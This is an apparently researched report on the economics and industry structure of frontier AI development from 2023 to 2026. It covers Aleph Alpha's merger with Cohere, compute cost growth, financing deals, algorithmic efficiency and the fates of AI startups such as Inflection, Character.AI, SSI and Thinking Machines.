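Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. By 2022 it had trained the Luminous family of models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and many Germans hoped the company would become a German rival to OpenAI. In November 2023 the company announced more than $500 million from a group that included the engineering company Bosch and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, welcomed the deal as a step towards independence in AI.

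The sum was less useful than it looked because only a little over €100 million was reportedly ordinary investment, and most of the rest was research funding and promised orders. Meanwhile, Meta and Mistral were giving away models that a German company could adapt for far less than it would cost to train its own. In 2024 Andrulis said that having a European language model was not enough to build a business on.

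The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* describes Aleph Alpha's shift to helping companies and public bodies use AI, regardless of who built the model. Mukherjee and Pasquini of Reuters report that it stopped developing large language models. It continued some research, including a design that better handles text in unfamiliar languages, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It also still made specialised models for customers in regulated industries.

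On 24 April 2026 Aleph Alpha and the Canadian company Cohere announced that they would merge. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) promises €500 million (about $600 million) from the Schwarz Group for Cohere's next funding round. The combined company will run its products on the Schwarz Group's cloud service, so some of the money may return to the group, as some of Amazon's investment in Anthropic returns to Amazon.

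The announcement calls the deal a joining of forces, but BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* cites a source who said Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha. Infinity Compliance, citing the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, reported that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90% of the combined company's shares. The *Financial Times* valued the combined company at about $20 billion, which would make Aleph Alpha's 10% worth about $2 billion. The combined company keeps Cohere's name, chief executive and global headquarters, and its intellectual property will stay in Canada.

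Both governments backed the plan, and TechCrunch reports that their digital ministers attended the announcement in Berlin. In October, Canada agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion in Cohere's new round, which could reach C$7 billion (about $5 billion). In return, Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and invest about $1.2 billion in computing there by 2030. Anthropic spends that much in 11 days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its spending.

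Germany ended up with a minority share in another country's national champion, which gives it some influence but not a frontier model of its own. Aleph Alpha's retreat also shows how a legible scaling path can hurt a small entrant, because the published methods that helped the company start also helped richer companies produce better models and give them away.

### Whether any of them is a frontier developer

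In late 2026, none of these organisations had a model close to the most capable available. Mistral came closest, but its Large 4 still trailed the best Chinese open models, which most estimates put four to seven months behind the American leaders. Mistral was therefore probably more than half a year behind the American leaders overall, though it was only slightly behind the Chinese models in coding.

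The next table gives estimates of training compute. Most of the figures assume six operations per active parameter per token. The figure for Large 4 assumes that Maier's count of 3,800 chips is right and that they ran for 60 days at 40% of their top speed, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The Grok-3 figure comes from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4's |
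|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 0.18 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.30 |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | about 2 × 10^25 | about 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.16 |
| Grok-3, for comparison | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 |

Large 4 needed roughly as much compute as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three and a half years earlier, and less than a twentieth of what xAI used for Grok-3. Better methods make Large 4 far more capable than GPT-4, but the leading developers have those methods too.

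Chips are only part of the problem, and more of them alone would not have made Apertus competitive. DeepSeek-V3 used less compute than Falcon-180B and about half as much as Apertus, but was much stronger than either. DeepSeek's developers chose a more efficient design and put more work into mathematics and code, while Apertus's Swiss team prioritised openness and support for many languages.

Mistral counts as a competitive developer because some customers would choose its product for paid work. Cohere may also count, though its annualised revenue was only $240 million around the time of the merger announcement, about 0.3% of Anthropic's late-2026 figure. Cohere has since grown quickly.

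### Rivals in reserve or local suppliers

These programmes might matter more later, partly because they employ people with the scarce experience of training large models. Mistral's science team, for example, has grown from three researchers to about 300. Because the scaling path is legible, a government that became alarmed could also see roughly what to pay for. South Korea's science ministry is already considering a separate programme for frontier-level models and wants support that goes beyond existing forms, according to 안 (2026) in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*.

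A large group of states could afford these sums together, but most states could not afford them alone. One per cent of France's yearly national income is a little over $30 billion, slightly less than Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. For the European Union, one per cent is about $200 billion, close to what Google expects to spend in the year. Paul Christiano expected rivals to form coalitions and share technology in wartime. The alliance between Cohere and Aleph Alpha is a small peacetime version of that.

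But a coalition would still have to obtain the chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whose argument Goldman summarises, points out that countries outside the United States and China depend on supply chains that those two countries control. The US government already requires licences for many chip exports, so it could slow a European crash programme at the start if it wanted to protect American companies' lead.

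Some critics doubt that states would choose the right companies. OPM Wire, a Canadian finance blog, argues that Cohere is absent from rankings of the models people pay to use, and that governments have no special ability to pick a winner. Germany's experience with Aleph Alpha supports the second claim. The Korean contest supports the narrower point that officials may reward usefulness at home over raw ability.

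For now, the case that these programmes serve local needs is much stronger than the case that they intensify competition at the frontier. No national programme is close enough to second place to affect the lead. A hospital in Lyon that can run Large 4 on its own machines may be safer from a cut-off, but this puts no pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI to hurry.

The value of national programmes as a reserve depends on how much warning governments get. New data centres take a year or more to build, and a team then needs months to train a model and correct its mistakes. A European or Korean programme could still become a serious project if the leaders take many years to go from today's systems to far more powerful ones. If that takes only a year or two, public money approved after the danger became obvious would probably arrive too late.

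## 2023–2026: Why rising costs did not keep out new developers

Economists had good reasons to expect that only a few companies would make frontier models. Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a developer pays for pretraining once, however many customers it has. Adapting the model to a particular kind of work costs much less, and so does answering each question. If two developers have the same training bill, the one with ten times the sales therefore spends a tenth as much on training per sale. One model can also check computer code, plan a holiday and edit a letter, so a developer that has paid for one use gets many others at little extra cost.

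When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, took 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google took 7%.

### The case for a few producers

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could. Water supply is the usual example, since a second network of pipes under the same streets would double the cost without delivering more water. If five developers each spend $1 billion on models of about the same quality, the industry spends $5 billion on what it could have had for $1 billion.

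A standard textbook model estimates how many companies such a market can hold. Suppose customers spend a total of S, split evenly among N similar companies. Competition pushes each company's profit margin down to 1/N, so each earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost, F. Companies enter until that profit just covers F, which gives N = √(S/F). A $16 billion market with a fixed cost of $1 billion per company has room for four companies. If the market grows to $64 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, it has room for eight.

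The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that the fixed cost often grows with the market. A salt company gains little from advertising because all salt is much the same, but a soft-drinks company can win customers with a famous brand, and a larger market justifies spending more on one. Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because companies choose how much to spend, and sunk because they can't recover the money if they fail. In the example, if the fixed cost also quadruples, to $4 billion, the larger market still has room for only four companies.

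A developer can nearly always get a better model by spending more on training, and can use scaling laws to estimate roughly how much better it will be. The published results that showed newcomers how to enter the field also gave the leaders a reason to keep increasing their spending, which raised the cost of staying at the frontier.

Korinek and Vipra's reasoning was close to Sutton's, though they didn't use his model. They argued that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, creating "a growing force towards natural monopoly". They also expected the market to grow, and said it was unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster. They noted that one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT, so AI developers lack the network effects that helped a few companies dominate social media.

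### How fast the costs rose

Epoch AI, cited by Korinek and Vipra, estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years. Spending on that compute grew more slowly, about 3.1-fold a year, because chips got cheaper. Epoch AI put the compute cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million. If spending kept growing 3.1-fold a year, the compute for a leading model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and a trillion dollars in about 2031.

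Developers' total computing budgets have grown at least as fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

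These budgets include the cost of serving customers, which is larger than the simple account of fixed and variable costs suggests. Epoch AI calculates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Its revenue was $4.5 billion, so serving customers took 60% of it. A larger developer doesn't automatically spend less on serving each customer. But computing for research and training cost another nine-tenths of revenue, which should have deterred anyone without a great deal of money.

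### What happened to the number of developers

Despite rising costs, the OECD's count of language-model developers grew from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026. Its count of models grew from 22 to 453, but this exaggerates the variety because each new version, size or context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) counts as a separate model, according to the OECD's method note, *AIKoD data*. The database covers only models that cloud companies sell to the public, and it probably misses some in China, where access is restricted.

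Korinek and Vipra had to revise their description of the market. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on the voting site now called Arena. The best model would win only about 58% of votes against the fourth best. xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

Prices fell too. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92% in less than 20 months while improving the model. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. Customers' bills did not necessarily fall, because an AI agent working through a long task uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

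The OECD's count of developers offering the best quality at their price, which rose from two to eight, is based on the AI Economic Frontier. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. Each model gets a quality score based on several common tests and a price per million tokens. The price is an average in which input tokens count for three-quarters and output tokens for one quarter, adjusted for hidden reasoning that the customer pays for. Each month, a model is on the frontier if no other model offers at least the same quality for less money.

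The models in this example are invented:

| Model | Quality score | Price per million tokens | On the economic frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10 | Yes, because nothing is better |
| B | 50 | $1 | Yes, because everything better costs more |
| C | 45 | $2 | No, because B is better and cheaper |
| D | 20 | $0.05 | Yes, because nothing is cheaper |

Three of the four models are on the economic frontier, but only A is on the capability frontier. D could come from a small company that has never trained a large model. The rise from two developers to eight therefore shows that more companies offer good value at some level of quality, but it is a poor measure of how many are close to the best.

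Few models stay on the economic frontier for long. In the two years to mid-2025, cheaper or better models replaced an average of 30% of those on it every month. Five or six developers had models on the frontier at different times, and about ten others were close behind.

### Investors with billions to risk

In 2023, revenue from customers could not have covered the cost of developing frontier AI, so developers needed other funding. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was worth only $3 billion that year. In late 2024, many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, which left little to pay for training.

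Investors were paying for a chance at much larger profits later. Suppose the winner's business will be worth $500 billion and a serious attempt costs $10 billion. An investor who thinks a developer has a 5% chance of winning expects $25 billion from a $10 billion stake. Twenty such developers could all raise money even if everyone knew that 19 would fail.

The prediction of a monopoly can therefore help explain why so many developers entered the market. Korinek and Vipra describe the same pattern in the early years of online platforms, when many companies accepted years of losses because each hoped to be the one that survived. If investors had expected lasting competition and thin profits, fewer would have had a reason to fund new developers.

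Scaling laws made the bet easier to accept because, as Korinek and Vipra say, they reduce the uncertainty companies face when they invest.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* counted nearly $100 billion of debt and equity raised by frontier AI companies. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it tried to restrict its rivals' access to capital by asking its investors, including Nvidia, not to fund them.

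### Suppliers that finance their customers

Critics use the term "circular financing" for deals like Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, in which some of the money returns to the investor as sales. Such deals helped fund new developers, since a chip supplier can accept a poor return on its investment if it also profits from the chips.

A supplier can also help a developer without providing the money itself. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since supplied for the plan.

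The largest deal pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs:

1. Investors led by funds that the firm Apollo manages agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for this deal.
2. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange for their sale. It then covers any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

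Most of the lenders with Broadcom's protection, who hold $24 billion of the debt, get 5.75% interest. Lenders of another $4.5 billion have no such protection and get 8.5%. The difference on $24 billion is $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise is probably worth less than that, because the protected lenders also have the right to be repaid first.

Investors lent another $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites, which a company called Fluidstack will rent to house Anthropic's chips. Although their models compete, Google is helping to finance Anthropic by promising to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

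Suppliers could find these promises hard to keep if demand for AI collapsed. Broadcom, for example, could lose orders for new chips in the same months that lenders asked it to cover Anthropic's debts. So far the lenders don't seem very worried. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for OpenAI and others as well as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion.

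This kind of lending better explains how a second company could match OpenAI's spending than how dozens of smaller developers got started. Anthropic already had billions of dollars in revenue. Smaller developers more often sold shares to their suppliers. Korinek and Vipra list Nvidia as an investor in Mistral and Inflection, and the cloud companies Alibaba and Tencent as investors in Moonshot.

### Computing for rent

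A developer that rents its chips doesn't need to raise enough money to build a data centre. A company could repeat GPT-4's training run on rented H100s for about $29 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own training. Failed runs, experiments and salaries would add substantially to that cost.

Renting also shifts some of the risk of failure from the developer to the data centre's owner. High fixed costs deter entry mostly when a company can't recover them, and the owner can look for other tenants if one fails. It can therefore risk renting to a newcomer that may not last. The developer still loses the money it spent on computing for an unsuccessful model, but that is much less than the cost of the building and everything in it.

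Even a developer that builds data centres for its own use may end up renting them to a rival. Clawdbytes' *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, and part of the second. xAI had built Colossus 1 to compete with companies such as Anthropic. It has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year.

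According to the same summary, the five largest frontier developers hold less than half of the world's AI computing, which leaves a large pool that someone might rent. But other customers already use much of that pool, and a newcomer has to bid against companies that can promise five years of payments. Renting makes it easy to arrange a training run on the scale of GPT-4's, but it helps much less with training the largest model of 2026.

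### A market that grew as fast as the costs

Korinek and Vipra had left open whether training costs or the market would grow faster. On the market side, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew fiftyfold, from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August.

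If the fixed cost of competing grew 3.1-fold a year, it rose about nineteenfold over the same period. The formula N = √(S/F) then implies room for about 60% more developers than before, since √(50/19) is about 1.6. If the fixed cost grew fourfold a year instead, as Anthropic's computing budget did, the increase would be only about 17%. The calculation is crude because it uses two companies' sales to represent the whole market, but at either rate of cost growth, the market grew slightly faster than was needed to keep the number of leading developers steady.

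This is close to what Sutton's theory predicts. The market grew vastly, and the leaders spent most of the gain on better models, which left no room for many more companies like them.

The formula can't explain a fivefold rise in the OECD's count because it assumes that all the companies sell the same thing and pay the same fixed cost. Most of the 47 developers spend far less than OpenAI and sell something different. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied how customers use models through Microsoft's cloud and the marketplace OpenRouter. It found that no model led in every kind of work, and that developers of open models accounted for much of the growth in numbers. Open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability. A company can enter at the low-priced end of the market without spending what it takes to compete at the top.

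### Why old capabilities become cheap

The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a developer that waits can pay much less for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of ability each year as its cost falls. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more ability each year, which also helps the richest developers.

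The usual estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that cost $100 million would cost $33 million a year later and $11 million after two years. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further, by about 1.3-fold a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which would bring the two-year figure to about $6.6 million.

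The leader keeps advancing in the meantime. In the next table, two developers each start with a budget of $100 million. The follower's budget stays the same, while the leader's triples every year. Both use methods that become three times as efficient each year. The last two columns show each developer's effective compute, which is its spending multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, scaled so that the starting level is 1.

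| Year | Cost of matching the original model | Leader's budget | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million | 81 | 9 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion | 729 | 27 |

In year 2 the follower can easily afford the world's best model from year 0, and can even match the best from year 1. But it is ninefold behind the current leader and falls another six months behind every year, so lower costs alone would never let it catch up.

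A follower can keep a steady distance if its budget grows as fast as the leader's. With the same rates, a developer that always spends a tenth as much as the leader stays about 13 months behind. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by an average of four months, which by this calculation would require about half the leader's budget. Few of their developers have close to that much money. Either the threefold rate is too low for them, or they are also learning from the leaders' work.

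The threefold rate could well be too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated from models released between 2023 and 2025 that the compute needed to match an earlier model, including post-training, fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 16, the compute for a result that first cost $100 million would cost about $400,000 two years later. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that all such estimates are very uncertain, and that changing some statistical assumptions could move them almost tenfold. It also suggests most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

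Small developers may gain less than the average figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. Both save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so costs would fall more slowly for a developer with a small budget than for the leader.

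A developer that trails the leaders can still earn money from a model with last year's abilities. André and colleagues point out that many customers would rather pay a tenth of the price for a model that is good enough. Pilz and colleagues note that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better one. Once an AI model does a customer's task as well as anyone could need, every developer that reaches that level can compete for the customer.

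In other tasks, even a small advantage is valuable. Rival trading firms or opposing sides in a lawsuit each want the better model and may pay far more for it. Frontier developers can keep these customers no matter how cheap last year's models become. Falling costs therefore explain why there are so many developers below the frontier much better than they explain why several companies have reached it.

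### How much concentration remains

The prediction of a few large producers has been more accurate about revenue than about the number of developers. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had more than half of it. Every other company that mainly develops models was earning less than $1 billion a year when last measured, though Zhipu has since passed that figure. The market went from one dominant supplier in 2023 to two in 2026, while dozens of others shared the rest with the technology giants.

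Further up the supply chain, entry has changed much less. According to the OECD brief, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips in 2023. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, a powerful supplier, could use its exclusive cloud contract to "strangle" OpenAI. Microsoft turned out to need OpenAI as a customer and did not do so, and OpenAI has since won the right to buy computing elsewhere.

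Many developers also share suppliers and investors, so they are less independent than their number suggests. In 2024 Microsoft and Nvidia were both investors in OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection. Google owns part of Anthropic, supplies its chips, has guaranteed rent on its data centres and competes with it. The race model of 2013 treats each team's capability as a separate random draw, but a shortage of TPUs would hold back both Google and Anthropic. A shortage that slows everyone equally may hardly change how far ahead in time the leader is, but a supplier that can choose who gets chips first can influence who leads.

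Suppliers can benefit from competition among their customers. Nvidia would have less bargaining power if one developer bought most of its chips, so it has a reason to keep several developers in business. That may be part of why it has invested in so many of them. But a group of developers that depends on a few companies for money and chips could shrink quickly if those companies withdrew their support.

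### If pretraining stopped improving models

In early 2025, some people thought the leaders were about to lose their main advantage. News reports said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been disappointed by their latest large training runs, and several researchers blamed a shortage of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, at a time when leading models were training on about 15 trillion. Under Chinchilla's rule, training on 20 times as much text calls for 400 times as much compute. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, developers would reach that level in a little over four years, although good text might run out sooner.

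Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar at Oxford, asked what would happen if larger training runs stopped producing much better models. The leaders would be stuck at a ceiling, which he called the pretraining frontier, while others caught up. The leaders would also buy fewer chips, which would lower chip prices and the cost of reaching the ceiling. Researchers might leave to start their own companies once they saw a chance to find the next breakthrough first.

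By the earlier arithmetic, if a model at the ceiling cost $1 billion to train and the cost fell threefold a year, training an equivalent model would cost about $110 million after two years and $12 million after four. A follower with a fixed budget would no longer fall further behind each year, because the leader's models would have stopped improving.

Caputo also expected funding to change. A large company can justify investing billions in one developer as long as scaling laws make the result fairly predictable. If progress depended on uncertain breakthroughs, investors might instead spread smaller sums across many developers. The path to the ceiling would be more legible than ever, but nobody could predict the cost of getting past it.

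He presented this as one possible future and gave reasons it might not happen. Reasoning models improve their answers by using more compute while they work, so companies with the most chips could keep their advantage. Developers can also use compute to generate training data or automate their own research. Any of these uses of compute would make scale valuable again.

The leaders kept finding uses for more compute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's budgets kept growing three- or fourfold a year, and both companies were borrowing and renting to get more chips. The OECD's count rose during the same period, so the new developers were not waiting for the leaders to stall. Caputo's argument is still a useful warning about the effects of a stall. If bigger training runs stopped being worth the money, the computing in Anthropic's largest chip lease, which runs for five years, could end up on the rental market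 at a price many more developers could afford.

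## 2024–2026: Which developers left, merged or came back

The cost of developing frontier models kept rising, and from 2024 several well-known startups stopped trying to keep up. Three of them made licence-and-hire deals, in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and pays to use its technology without buying the company. Others turned to smaller models or applications, merged with another company, or found investors whose funding let them stay independent.

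| Outcome | Developer | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-and-hire deal | Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Adept | June 2024 | Amazon hired David Luan and much of the team |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Character.AI | August 2024 | Google hired both founders and about 30 researchers |
| Smaller models or applications | 01.AI | January 2025 | Stopped training very large models |
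| Smaller models or applications | Baichuan | 2025 | Narrowed its work to medicine |
| Merger | xAI | February 2026 | Became part of SpaceX |
| Merger | Cohere and Aleph Alpha | April 2026 | Agreed to combine under Cohere's name |
| Continued independence | Safe Superintelligence | Late 2026 | Had money but no public model |
| Continued independence | Thinking Machines | Late 2026 | Had released one large model |

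Lazzaro (2024), in *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race*, reports that critics see licence-and-hire deals as a way around the antitrust review that could block an ordinary takeover. The deals are also quick, and the buyer can ignore any part of the startup it doesn't want.

### Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. It raised $225 million that year and another $1.3 billion in June 2023, from Microsoft, Nvidia and several billionaires. Its product was Pi, a free chatbot with a friendly, supportive manner.

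Inflection trained its own models for Pi. Inflection-2, announced in November 2023, was trained on 5,000 H100 chips with about 10^25 operations, roughly half of GPT-4's training compute. On 7 March 2024 the company released Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4's performance with 40% of the compute.

Twelve days later, Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft with most of their colleagues. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. That was less than half what the startup had raised.

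Inflection said it would now build custom models for businesses. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users, but the company had not found a good way to make money from them. In November 2024 its new chief executive, Sean White, said Inflection was no longer competing to build the next generation of models.

Former Inflection staff continued to develop AI models at Microsoft, where Suleyman took charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as chief scientist. In August 2025 the division released MAI-1-preview, which it had trained on about 15,000 H100s, three times as many as Inflection-2 had used.

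### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and started Character.AI, which lets people chat with imitations of celebrities and fictional characters. The company trained its own language models and raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. Training one model on the scale of Google's Gemini Ultra would have used most or all of that money.

In August 2024 both founders of Character.AI went back to Google with about 30 researchers, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its chatbots but switched to other companies' models. That October its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the *Financial Times* that competing with the largest developers had become "insanely expensive" and that training frontier models was "difficult to finance on even a very large start-up budget".

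Perella's explanation is believable, but he gave it two months after Character.AI had lost the people who knew how to build such models. By then the company would have struggled to continue even with more money. Google made Shazeer one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

### Whether an exit removes a rival

All three licence-and-hire deals reduced the number of independent developers but did little to reduce the number of experienced people working on large models, because those people moved to companies with far more chips.

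When a startup closes, the effect on the leading developer's lead depends on who hires the startup's researchers. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some scale, the runner-up 90 and the startup 60. If the researchers join the runner-up and raise it to 93, the lead shrinks from 10 to 7, even though the field has one fewer developer. If they join the leader and raise it to 103, the lead grows to 13.

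In 2024 OpenAI was still ahead by most measures, and none of the three deals sent a team there. The deals probably narrowed OpenAI's lead slightly, if they changed it at all. The evidence for an effect is stronger for Google's deal, since by November 2025 Gemini was good enough to alarm Sam Altman. But thousands of people work on Gemini, and nobody outside Google can say how much Shazeer's return contributed.

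In 2024, Britain's competition regulator decided that hiring Inflection's team amounted to a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. That seems right for the chatbot market of the time. It is less reassuring about the longer term, because a weak startup can still have an idea that nobody else is pursuing. In the 2013 race model, each developer that leaves means one fewer random draw.

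Google has taken in researchers from failing startups, but people have also left it to start new companies. In December 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to speed up scientific research with AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company already has 43 staff.

### 01.AI and Baichuan

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, founded 01.AI in 2023. In October 2024 its Yi-Lightning model reached sixth place on Arena, and Lee said it had cost only about $3 million to train. Three months later he announced that 01.AI would stop training very large models. He thought only the biggest companies could afford to keep doing so. Some of its researchers moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and 01.AI began selling business software that ran on DeepSeek's models.

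Wang Xiaochuan, who had built the search company Sogou, founded Baichuan in 2023. Baichuan raised about 5 billion yuan (roughly $690 million) in July 2024, then cut back its other work to focus on medicine. In August 2025 it released a medical model called M2, which it built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead of paying to pretrain its own.

Both companies had the skill to build a good model. They left because, like Aleph Alpha in Germany, they faced richer competitors that gave away models about as good as any they could afford to train. A startup with a few hundred million dollars had more to gain from adapting a free model than from training its own.

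### Famous founders without a product

A second group of startups raised more money than Inflection had, often with nothing to sell. Their main asset was a founder with a long record at a leading developer. In *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (November 2025), Axios doubted that this would be enough, because frontier AI required enormous computing power and a tolerance for years of losses, which favoured companies like Google and Meta. Axios expected the giants to buy some of the startups.

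Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a safe superintelligent system without selling anything along the way. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025. SSI declined, and Gross, its chief executive, left for Meta.

In July 2026 SSI still had no product or revenue, but investors valued it at $32 billion. Nvidia then bought a stake that SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Neither company disclosed the price, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at about $5 billion and suggested that Nvidia would probably get the money back through chip sales.

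SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested after seeing some of SSI's secret research. SSI is therefore a poor fit for the idea that published results drew developers in. Its backers are betting on research that outsiders can't see, although SSI plans to scale it in the familiar way, by using many more chips. Globes relayed speculation that SSI's model could keep learning after training by changing its parameters as it reads. In late August one investor, Gavin Baker, expected a launch within days, but SSI does not seem to have released a model since.

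Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. The company first sold Tinker, a service for adapting other developers' models. On 15 July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports 45 trillion tokens of training data, including images, audio and video. That works out to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or half of GPT-4's training compute.

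The company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available and presented it as a good starting point for customers who want to make their own version. In blind comparisons of web applications on Design Arena, Inkling scored 1,257, level with Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the top model on Arena four months earlier. Claude Sonnet 5 led with 1,333. Inkling did less well overall, trailing some Chinese models as well as the American leaders.

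Inkling owed a good deal to those Chinese models. Its design drew on DeepSeek-V3, and its post-training used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report. A startup less than two years old could therefore produce a respectable large model partly from others' public work, as a legible path should allow, although catching the leaders is harder.

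The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was discussing a raise at a valuation of at least $40 billion. In September, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) put the sum under discussion at $5–6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. The company was still preparing the round in November, according to the Russian news report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). A third of the team had left by then, some of them for Meta, but investors still seemed willing to value the company at more than triple its previous valuation.

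### The return of xAI and Meta

Large companies have had more chances to recover. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed developers, and Meta fell well behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, and Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work under Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The investment was more than nine times the total Inflection raised as a frontier developer.

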